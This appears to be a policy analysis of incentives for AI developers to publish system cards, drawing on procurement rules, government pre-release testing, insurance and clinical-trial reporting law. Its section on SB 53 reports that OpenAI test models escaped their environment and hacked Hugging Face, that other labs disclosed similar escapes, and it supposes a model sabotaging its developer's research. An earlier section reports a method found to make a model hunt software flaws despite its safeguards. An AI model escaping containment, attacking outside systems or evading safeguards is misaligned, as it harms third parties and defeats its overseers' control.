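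No developer is known to have lost a major customer because a card was late or missing. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026, and the Midas Project argued that the company may have broken California law by publishing no transparency report with it, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77*. *AISN #77* also reported that Grok 4.5 had the second-best score on a coding benchmark, which probably mattered more than a transparency report to a customer who wanted help with coding.

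The lack of known cases is only weak evidence, because companies seldom announce which model they rejected or why. A better test would be to check whether sales jump in the week a late card comes out, as they should if cautious customers had been waiting for it. Developers have the daily sales figures, but none has published such an analysis. Unravelling requires customers to notice a missing card and pay less, and there is currently no good evidence that they do either.

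### What public buyers ask for

Governments are large customers and can require documentation from vendors through their purchasing rules. The Office of Management and Budget's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires US agencies to request a model, system or data card whenever they invite bids for a large language model. They must also ask for the vendor's acceptable use policy, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. A commentator quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) said the memo "rewards disciplined AI platforms".

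The reward for good documentation looks modest. The memo carries out a presidential order against "woke AI", so agencies are supposed to use the documents to check that a model is truthful and politically neutral. A vendor could meet the requirements without mentioning biological weapons. The memo sets no minimum length or standard of evidence for the card, and the vendor has to give it to the agency but not publish it. Agencies may use the documents to compare bids but don't have to, so a thorough card may score no better than a basic one. The rules don't apply to national security systems, where dangerous capabilities may matter most, and they expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

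Individual agencies can go further. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a contract clause that requires vendors to document a system's limitations and known risks throughout the contract. The department can also ask how the vendor tested the system against deliberate attacks before deployment. If a vendor fails to fix a breach in time, the department can withhold payment, record the failure for future bids, or end the contract. The department also tells its buyers to judge bids partly on risk mitigation, which could reward a vendor with good evidence.

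This is the strongest incentive among these American rules, because a vendor can lose money over poor documentation even after winning the contract. However, the clause doesn't yet cover the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories. Those laboratories include the ones that design nuclear weapons, so they have some of the government's best experts on the dangers that system cards describe.

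Vendors can also object to the government's terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed its own AI contract clause in March 2026 and substantially revised it by June after companies objected, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). One issue for contractors was whether they could keep trade secrets out of the documentation.

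Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build products on those models. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties. It must also cover the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, how to connect it to other software, and the type and source of its training data. Developers that sign the Code of Practice also promise to answer customers' requests for more information, normally within 14 days.

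This helps a small company that has no bargaining power. But the list mostly covers how to use the model, and the detailed safety evaluations of the most powerful models go to the AI Office. The developer doesn't have to publish the documents it gives customers. Since every competitor must supply the same basic information, no developer can win business by offering it.

### Contracts for developers with and without cards

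In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google and xAI, a month after making a similar award to OpenAI. Six days before the announcement, an earlier version of xAI's Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI launched Grok 4 the next day without a system card, and didn't publish one until late August. Its contract had the same maximum value as Anthropic's, although Anthropic's system card for its latest model was 120 pages long.

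The award doesn't prove that officials ignored safety. They had presumably begun negotiating well before Grok 4 came out, the Pentagon can test models itself, and $200 million was the most the contract could pay. The award also came five months before the budget office's memo, though the memo might have made no difference because it exempts national security systems. But if the Pentagon had wanted to reward published documentation, it could at least have waited for the card before announcing the contract.

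A coalition of civil society groups later warned the budget office that buying Grok would violate the presidential order on neutral AI, according to a Lawfare article by a member of one of those groups. The author thought the administration cared about bias in its written policies but not in practice. If so, requiring agencies to collect documents about bias will do little to change what they buy.

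Anthropic lost federal business despite publishing long system cards. In February 2026, the administration told agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was over terms of use, so it isn't evidence that thorough documentation loses contracts, but it suggests that the government cares far more about whether a developer accepts its terms than about how well the developer documents its models.

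### Government testing before release

In 2026 the US government began to influence when frontier models came out, but it sought access to the models rather than public documentation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, some of whom they choose with the government. The order doesn't ask developers to publish anything, and it rules out basing compulsory licences on this process.

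Events that month made the process look less voluntary. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, the government banned foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The reported reason was that Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 search for software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American, so it suspended access for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic then worked with the government on a better system for blocking such attempts, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The commerce secretary said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

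OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-5.6. It limited the model to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and released it publicly 13 days later. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Anthropic had called the flaw in Fable 5 "narrow" and wanted a common standard for judging how serious such flaws are.

In both cases, access to the model and stronger safeguards seem to have satisfied the government. Anthropic had already published one of the longest cards in the industry, but that didn't prevent the ban. A developer that wants to launch on time therefore has more to gain from preparing for government testers than from improving its card. TechTarget (2026) doubted that the process would be voluntary in practice for companies that want federal contracts. If it isn't, those companies have even more reason to put preparing for testers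 first.

This priority is partly reasonable from a safety point of view. A tester with access to the model can find flaws the developer missed, while a card contains only what the developer found and chose to report. Thirty days is also ten times as long as Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. If a launch has to wait for government testers anyway, staff can finish the card in the meantime, so the developer has less excuse for publishing it late.

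The public learns very little from these tests, however. The White House finished a framework for them by its 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House wouldn't reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A hospital or a bank can't choose a model for doing well on a classified test if it never learns the result.

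The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The government also has not published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres review the assessments and that the standards agency NIST publish the criteria. This would add some time but make the government's judgement more useful to everyone else. A short public statement of what officials tested, and for how long, would also help.

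### How insurance could make documentation pay

Insurers have a stronger interest in safety evidence than most customers because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Suppose a business wants $10 million of cover for an AI agent that handles refunds. An insurer that knows little about the agent might assume a 3% annual chance of a full loss, so it would need to charge at least $300,000 a year. If good evidence lowers its estimate to 1%, it can charge $100,000. The customer saves $200,000 a year, and a developer whose documentation provided that evidence could charge more for its model or win the sale.

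Because every customer can use the same system card, the saving could add up to $200 million a year across a thousand such customers. However, much of the risk depends on how each business uses the model, such as whether the agent can issue a refund without a person's approval. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask what safeguards the customer has in its own system and how well its staff understand AI, which a system card can't cover.

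Insurers could also use exclusions, clauses that remove certain losses from a policy. A business might persuade its insurer to drop an AI exclusion by showing that it had chosen a well-tested model. Or the insurer could refuse cover unless an auditor had checked the system against a recognised standard. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers take such audits into account, and say the audits might eventually become a minimum condition for cover.

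Trout and colleagues credit the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims, with helping to reduce deaths sharply while making insurance easier to get. AI insurers could learn from claims in the same way, but they would need honest accounts of what went wrong. After cybersecurity breaches, lawyers have often kept such accounts from being written down.

### What insurers do now

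Most cover for AI agents is still "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. The insurer may have to pay for an AI failure but never charged for the risk, so a business pays the same premium whether its model has a 300-page model card or none. Insurers may also be too confident in their customers. Nearly half of the Lloyd's of London underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses report mature governance of agents.

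Other insurers have begun to exclude AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to remove generative AI from general liability policies using standard clauses from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for the industry. Like silent cover, a blanket exclusion doesn't reward documentation, because a customer loses protection however carefully it chose its model. Trout and colleagues think exclusions may be necessary but warn that they leave businesses without support. In one survey they cite, more than 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for frontier AI.

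A few companies do sell insurance that depends on evidence. The AI Underwriting Company, where Trout works, has a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and links its insurance to certification against it. Armilla, which sells cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's, assesses how well an AI system performs before insuring it. These policies are the closest thing to the reward that optimists describe, but they depend on a test or audit of the customer's product, and the frontier developer's system card is at most background reading.

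Insurers also have a good reason to avoid the risks a system card describes best. If one widely used model has a serious flaw, thousands of businesses could file claims in the same week. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at the model's developer. Insurers that follow this advice will reward a business for its own controls but have little reason to care how well OpenAI or Anthropic documents a model.

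Insurers could reward a good card more directly when they cover developers themselves, but the cover available is small beside the possible claims. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Trout and colleagues think the worst dangers will need special arrangements, such as a fund that developers own jointly or a government guarantee. A jointly owned fund could be a strong incentive for good documentation, because each developer would help pay for its rivals' disasters and so would want to see their test results.

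Trout and colleagues think that AI insurance cover worth billions of dollars is possible by 2030 if insurers work together. Brundage and colleagues want governments to speed this up by requiring frontier developers to hold insurance that explicitly covers AI risks to win public contracts, and by including audits in purchasing rules. This is sensible because it would give developers a reason to satisfy an insurer that loses money when a reassuring claim turns out to be wrong.

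### The rewards compared with the cost of a delay

The table sets out what a developer might gain from each group.

| Who could reward the developer | What seems to earn the reward | Known size |
|---|---|---|
| Users of free models | A basic card | Downloads up 29% in one batch of models, no clear effect in the other |
| Business customers | Performance, security and price | No public figures on the effect of a card |
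| US agencies | A basic card, given privately | Contracts of up to $200 million, one of them for a developer whose newest model had no card |
| US security officials | Access to the model | Avoiding delays like those of 13 and 19 days in summer 2026 |
| Insurers | Tests and audits of the customer's product | No published discount for a better system card |

Developers don't publish what a delayed launch costs them, so comparing that cost with the value of a contract requires made-up figures. Suppose a new model will earn an extra $50 million of profit a week until a better one replaces it on a fixed date. Delaying the launch two weeks to finish the safety documentation then costs $100 million. A $200 million government contract with a 25% profit margin earns $50 million in total, so the delay would lose money even if the developer won the contract because of the documentation.

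Hiring more people is much cheaper. If 20 specialists each cost $500,000 a year, an extra month of their time costs about $830,000. The card would cover that cost if it raised the chance of winning the same contract by only about two percentage points.

So even weak rewards could justify writing a better card, but not delaying a launch. A developer with enough staff would publish a thorough card on time, and one that had fallen behind on its card would launch without it. Anthropic has behaved roughly like the first developer in 2026, and Google behaved roughly like the second with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 19 days without Fable 5 would have cost the developer in this example about $136 million, so a government that cared about published documentation could easily make it worth delaying a launch for.

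## Does a legal duty to publish overcome the incentives?

Customers and insurers give developers little reward for publishing a system card on time, so governments may have to require it. The closest long-running test of such a duty is in medicine. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to publish their results, generally within a year of completion. Reporting has improved considerably, but in 2019 most trials still missed the deadline, and in 2026 almost three in ten trials that the law probably covers had still not reported results. The regulator isn't known to have fined anyone, although most sponsors that received a warning quickly complied.

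Frontier developers should be easier to police because there are so few of them. But California's SB 53 mostly requires them to keep promises they write themselves, which gives their lawyers a reason to make those promises vague.

### What sponsors of clinical trials must publish

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 is meant to prevent selective reporting of trial results. It requires the sponsor of a covered trial to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register run by the US National Library of Medicine. The deadline is one year after the last participant's final check-up for the trial's main outcome. Sponsors enter the results in standard tables, so they can't substitute a favourable summary.

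*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the law mostly covers trials in which researchers give people a drug, biological product or medical device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. Phase 1 drug trials, the small early tests in people, are exempt, as are feasibility studies of devices, observational studies and studies of behaviour. The register had more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and the law didn't apply to most of them.

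A sponsor can get a certificate of delay if the FDA hasn't yet approved the product or the new use that the trial tested, or in exceptional circumstances. These certificates mostly protect companies when rivals could gain the most from the results. Greenblatt's suggestion that AI companies hold back details of unreleased models for a few months has the same purpose.

For its first decade the law was hard to apply because people disagreed about which trials it covered. A government rule that took effect in January 2017 tied coverage to specific entries on the register, so outsiders could work out whether most trials were overdue. The rule also set out fines of up to $10,000 a day. Adjusted for inflation, the maximum is now $15,107, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial* (2026). A sponsor that was a year late with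 one trial could in principle owe about $5.5 million.

### How many trials had results

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked every trial they could identify as due to report results under the clarified rule by 16 September 2019. Excluding 666 trials with certificates of delay left 4,209. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of these (40.9%) and late for another 964, which brought the total to 63.8%. The remaining 1,523 trials had no results. The median time from completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. The share submitted on time had stopped rising in July 2018, only six months after the first of these trials fell due.

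After adjusting for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities, hospitals and similar sponsors. Experience mattered even more, as the quarter of sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of the quarter with the fewest. If a small sponsor had a 10% chance of reporting on time, 12 times the odds would mean a chance of about 57%. The US government did worst, reporting only 31.4% of its own trials on time.

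These figures probably don't exaggerate the violations much, since the researchers left out trials whose status was unclear. They didn't check the quality of the posted results, but they cite earlier research showing that register entries are generally of high quality and in many respects more complete than journal articles. This suggests that standard tables can improve what people publish as well as whether they publish, so they might also help with thin system cards.

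The table compares this study with an earlier American study, a European study by some of the same researchers, and the FDA's recent count.

| Source | Trials examined | Results on time | Results at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2015 | US trials highly likely to be covered | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| Goldacre and colleagues, 2018 | Trials due on the European register | Not given | 49.5% |
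| DeVito and colleagues, 2020 | US trials due under the 2017 rule | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| FDA (2026) | US trials highly likely to be covered | Not given | 70.4% |

The rise from 13.4% to 40.9% somewhat overstates the improvement, because Anderson and colleagues worked before the 2017 rule and couldn't avoid counting some trials that the law didn't cover. But the difference is large enough that sponsors probably did respond to the clearer duty. The later rise from 63.8% to 70.4% is less impressive, because sponsors have had more time to post late results for old trials, which would raise the second figure even if nobody had become more punctual.

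Trials under almost no legal duty to report results give a rough idea of what happens without one. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* measured British trials on the American register in October 2020 against the World Health Organization's best-practice standard. About nine in ten of the trials that should have had results by then had none on the register, and the study counted only four of those as violations of US law. That count was probably much too low, because a US court had ruled in February 2020 that the duty also applied to older trials. Some of these universities may have published their results elsewhere, but voluntary standards had clearly not led them to post results on this register.

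### Why sponsors didn't report

Sponsors had several possible reasons for missing the deadline, and they closely resemble the explanations for poor system cards.

Many sponsors weren't organised to report. According to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, only 35% of the American academic organisations in a survey published in 2018 had a policy on reporting results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who follow the FDA closely, say in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (2026) that in their experience the usual causes of noncompliance are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about whose job it is to report. Sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists. Lawyers who advise companies may prefer innocent explanations, but the better reporting record of large, experienced sponsors supports these explanations.

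Until 2017, sponsors who missed the deadline had a good excuse, because the law was unclear. That explains much less after 2017, since most sponsors missed the deadline even for trials that the new rule clearly covered. A precise definition of a frontier model, like the one in SB 53, should therefore prevent some arguments about what the law covers without ensuring that developers publish.

Companies have a better reporting record than universities and government agencies, despite having more to lose from a failed trial. The difference was even larger on the European register, where companies had reported 68% of their due trials and other sponsors 11%. This suggests that concealment is not the main reason for poor reporting, although the FDA blames it. The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, said in April 2026 that companies were suppressing unfavourable results "far too often".

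One detail in the American data does fit Makary's explanation. DeVito and colleagues found that once a trial was overdue, a company was less likely than other sponsors to report it at all. A company with a compliance department that still hasn't reported is more likely to have decided not to than a university, which may be disorganised and report late, though the company may have closed down. So staff shortages and poor organisation probably explain most missing results, while concealment explains a smaller number that could matter more to patients.

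A missing entry also doesn't always mean the results are secret. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* traced 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results on the register, but 69% had them in a journal article. Even so, only 58% had published results in any form within two years of completion.

Finally, sponsors faced little risk of being penalized. DeVito and colleagues estimated that by September 2019 the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines under strict enforcement. They found no public record of any enforcement action by the agency under the 2017 rule. The agency told them that it wanted voluntary compliance and would concentrate on the riskiest trials and on repeat offenders. Congress had also given the FDA these duties without new funding.

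### What persuaded them

A direct warning from the regulator has the best record. The FDA's first formal step is a pre-notice, a letter that identifies a possible violation and asks the sponsor to correct it. Researchers obtained 58 of these letters through freedom of information requests and found that 90% of recipients had promptly supplied the missing information, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Should Get Far More Aggressive About Clinical Trial Reporting, Study Says*. The study had no comparison group, and some recipients might have reported soon anyway. Still, 90% is a very high response rate for sponsors that had already ignored a legal deadline.

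The FDA sent only 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026, or about 18 a year, according to Wicks and Clissold. On 30 March 2026, it sent informal reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. At 18 a year, sending a pre-notice for each of those trials would take about 170 years.

If a sponsor ignores a pre-notice, the FDA can issue a formal notice of noncompliance. The sponsor then has 30 days to correct the problem or risk a fine. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement lists eight such notices from 2021 to mid-2026 and no fines. Six of the cases have a response letter, dated about three and a half to ten months after the notice. That is much longer than the 30 days allowed, though most of these sponsors had presumably already ignored at least one letter. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026)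 reports that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October.

So the threat of a fine seems to work even though the FDA doesn't carry it out, at least on sponsors who know that someone is looking at their trial. This may not last. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency responded to a petition from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, by agreeing to publish its pre-notices but refusing to start imposing fines, citing its discretion. A sponsor's lawyer who reads that decision could reasonably conclude that there is no hurry to answer a pre-notice.

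Public trackers are cheaper than letters from a regulator but appear to have a smaller effect. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre run a daily-updated website that names each sponsor with overdue results. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, had already argued for public audits, along with better data and accountability for individuals. UAEM later used the tracker to choose sponsors with poor records and press them to improve. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that compliance among the 39 sponsors rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. Some sponsors improved notably, others got worse, and UAEM had no comparison group. Three months may also be too short to see the full effect.

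Naming sponsors seems to work better when someone powerful also presses them. In January 2019 the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to British universities about clinical trial results missing from the European register, and warned that those with poor records might have to explain themselves to Parliament. Several large universities then posted many of the missing results. The tracker for that register had published each university's record a few months earlier, so its influence is hard to separate from the committee's. But in October 2020 most of the universities' results were still missing from the American register, which Parliament wasn't pressing them about.

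The risk of losing funding could be a stronger incentive still. UAEM points out that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, can withhold grants from researchers who haven't reported earlier trials. A university that would tolerate a low ranking might act quickly to protect its grants. However, the government's own trials have a poor reporting record, so federal agencies probably haven't pressed very hard. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that agencies can't buy a model without an adequate public card, which would require much more than the basic documents they now ask vendors for.

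### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report at launch, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek that penalty. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that whistleblowers can sue to enforce their own protections, but can win only court orders and legal fees. Customers have no right to sue over a missing report.

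The fine is tiny for a large developer. In the earlier example of a model that earns $50 million a week, $1 million is less than three and a half hours of profit. The daily fines in the trial law would reach that amount after 67 days and keep growing. Under SB 53, a developer that has already missed the deadline may face the same fine whether it publishes a week late or a month late, unless a court treats each day as a new violation or reduces the penalty for a shorter delay. Embarrassment and the cost of fighting the state in court are probably better deterrents than the fine.

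Enforcement also depends heavily on what outsiders happen to notice. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so it has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. These are enough to catch a skipped card, since anyone can see on launch day that it's missing. They are much less reliable for catching a thin one, because only people inside the company know which tests it ran and what it left out.

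No developer is known to have paid a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, although the Midas Project has publicly accused OpenAI and SpaceXAI of breaking the law. The accusation against SpaceXAI concerns the missing report for Grok 4.5. The law had been in force for less than a year, and careful investigations take time, so it is too early to conclude that California will be as lenient as the FDA.

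SB 53 also didn't require OpenAI to report the year's most prominent safety incident, according to the state (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Under the law, a developer's loss of control over a model generally counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

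In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed, but extending it was in the company's interest for the same reason that Anthropic gained from supporting it. OpenAI had already taken the bad publicity for its own incident, so it would benefit from a rule that made its rivals disclose theirs.

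The amendment would partly address Greenblatt's concern about internal use before launch, but OpenAI's definition is narrow. For example, it wouldn't cover a model that sabotaged its developer's own research unless the model also threatened someone else's data.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The accusation against OpenAI is a useful test of SB 53 because it concerns a promise the company wrote itself. In the safety framework that the law requires, OpenAI promised in May 2026 to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier called for different safeguards.

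Nolan and Forlini found no tiers in the system cards for the next three releases (the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September). The Midas Project counted at least three violations in 2026. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that companies could choose their own rules but "you have to follow through". OpenAI says it complied, and replied that the May document explained how the practices in its older Preparedness Framework fitted specific regulatory requirements.

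The omission is easy to confirm, but whether it broke the law is harder to say. OpenAI's reply seems to treat the May document as a guide to its existing practices rather than a list of new commitments. That reading is awkward because the company said it would assign tiers to each new model. OpenAI might better argue that it had assigned the tiers privately, since a promise to assign a tier isn't quite a promise to publish it. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and a reader would expect a summary to include the overall rating.

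Readers lost fairly little on cyberattacks and weapons, because OpenAI rated the same dangers under the older framework. The gap is more serious for loss of control. Astra's card includes many results on this subject but not OpenAI's overall judgement of how dangerous they are, which could have committed the company to stronger safeguards. The missing tier for manipulation is also awkward, because OpenAI in 2025 stopped testing for persuasion before release and would probably have had to resume those tests to assign one.

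If the state proved three violations and got the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million. The company could probably have avoided the dispute by adding four short paragraphs to each card, so neither the fine nor the work involved explains the omission very well. One plausible explanation is poor coordination between the staff who wrote the new framework and those who wrote the cards. Another is that OpenAI was reluctant to quantify the risk of loss of control in the months when its agents were breaking into other people's systems.

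### Why vague promises are safer

The threat of private lawsuits already gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, and SB 53 gives them another. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because OpenAI had made a promise that outsiders could check.

Suppose two developers each release ten models a year and do the same safety work. The first promises to publish a risk tier for each of four dangers with every model, or 40 tiers a year. If it misses four of them, it could owe up to $4 million. The second promises only to "assess significant risks as appropriate", so nobody can show that it broke its promise, even though its cards have the same gaps. The law therefore penalises the developer that told the public more about its plans, which gives that developer a good reason to copy its rival's wording the following year.

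SB 53 lets a large developer revise its framework in this way if it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains the change. Critics could then see that the developer had weakened a promise, but the state couldn't stop it from doing so.

Some pressures limit how vague a developer can be. SB 53 lists topics that each framework must cover, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice need a fairly detailed framework for European regulators anyway. Precise commitments also please employees and help recruitment, and a company that deleted them straight after an accusation would attract bad publicity. Still, none of these pressures guarantees that a developer will make a promise a court could easily enforce.

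Trial sponsors can't escape in this way, because the government decides which results they have to report. But a sponsor still chooses what its trial will measure, and has to put that on the register at the start. AI legislation could work similarly, letting developers choose their own tests but requiring them to say in advance what each test was, what result would cause concern and where they would publish the results. Anyone could then point out that a promised result was missing from the card, and the developer would have less room to adjust a threshold after seeing the score.

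### What other states are adding

In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) take a more hopeful view of SB 53. They describe the law as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules that might soon be out of date. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the results, while public bodies check what they say. Some contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic or in California's government, so they may be somewhat more sympathetic to this approach than an outside critic.

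Much depends on decisions California still has to make. Carnegie's list includes which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. Clear official guidance on what a framework must contain would leave developers less room to fill one with vague promises. The clinical trial record shows the risk of waiting too long, because the US government took a decade to clarify which trials its law covered.

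Other states have used California's law as a starting point. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It originally differed considerably from SB 53, but IAPP's *The new frontier* explains that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two closely into line. New York's penalties still differ, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. These amounts are small for a large developer, but the higher penalty for later violations gives it some reason to correct its procedures after the first.

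Illinois goes furthest on verification. Its law requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit of their compliance every year, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). This answers much of ARI's criticism, because an auditor can look at internal records instead of waiting for a whistleblower. But audits make the wording of promises even more important, because a company that promised only to act "as appropriate" has given the auditor nothing specific to check and will pass easily. Illinois would get much more from its audits if the law or the regulator also set minimum tests.

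New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer its law, while Illinois has given that job to its emergency management agency, in consultation with the attorney general. KPMG also lists a fee that large developers pay toward a state's administrative costs. The FDA has rarely used its powers, which suggests that a secure budget could matter more than the size of the maximum fine.

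### How far the comparison goes

The biggest reason to expect better results in AI is the small number of companies. The FDA has to watch thousands of trial sponsors, many of them small teams that disband after one trial, while a state needs to watch only a handful of large developers whose public launches all make the news. One official could check on launch day whether a card existed and contained the required parts, and send a letter that afternoon if it didn't. If AI companies respond to such letters as trial sponsors have, skipped cards could become rare at very little cost.

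A letter would do less about thin cards, because officials first have to know what is missing. Trial registration partly solves this problem, because anyone can see when a sponsor has registered a trial but never posted the results. Developers don't register their safety tests, so they can leave out a test with an embarrassing result without leaving a visible gap in the record. Even trial registration is incomplete, as sponsors registered only 64% of the California universities' trials in advance.

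The pace of AI development also makes enforcement harder. Doctors may prescribe a drug for decades, so trial results that arrive a year late can still help most of the patients who will ever take it. But an AI developer may replace its best model within a few months. The FDA's quickest listed case took three and a half months. If the state took that long to get a missing card, many customers might already have moved to the next model.

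| | Clinical trials | Frontier models | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registration in advance** | Sponsors list a covered trial and its planned outcomes around the time it starts | Developers don't have to list their planned tests | No: a missing trial result leaves a visible gap, but a missing safety test usually doesn't |
| **Fixed fields** | Standard tables for results | Summaries, judged largely against the developer's own framework | No: officials can identify an incomplete trial entry much more easily than a thin card |
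| **Speed** | Results due after a year, for products that people may use for decades | Report due at launch, for models that may last only months | Partly: both laws set a clear deadline, but delay does more damage in AI |
| **Number of firms** | More than 2,200 sponsors and researchers received reminders in 2026 | A handful of large developers | No, and the difference makes AI easier to police |
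| **Penalties** | Up to $15,107 a day, with no known fines | Up to $1 million per violation in California, with no known fines so far | Largely: in both fields, the threat depends on whether officials follow up |
| **Reasons for not publishing** | Mostly poor organisation, with some concealment | Probably a similar mixture, but in companies with far more money | Partly: a frontier developer has less excuse for lacking staff |
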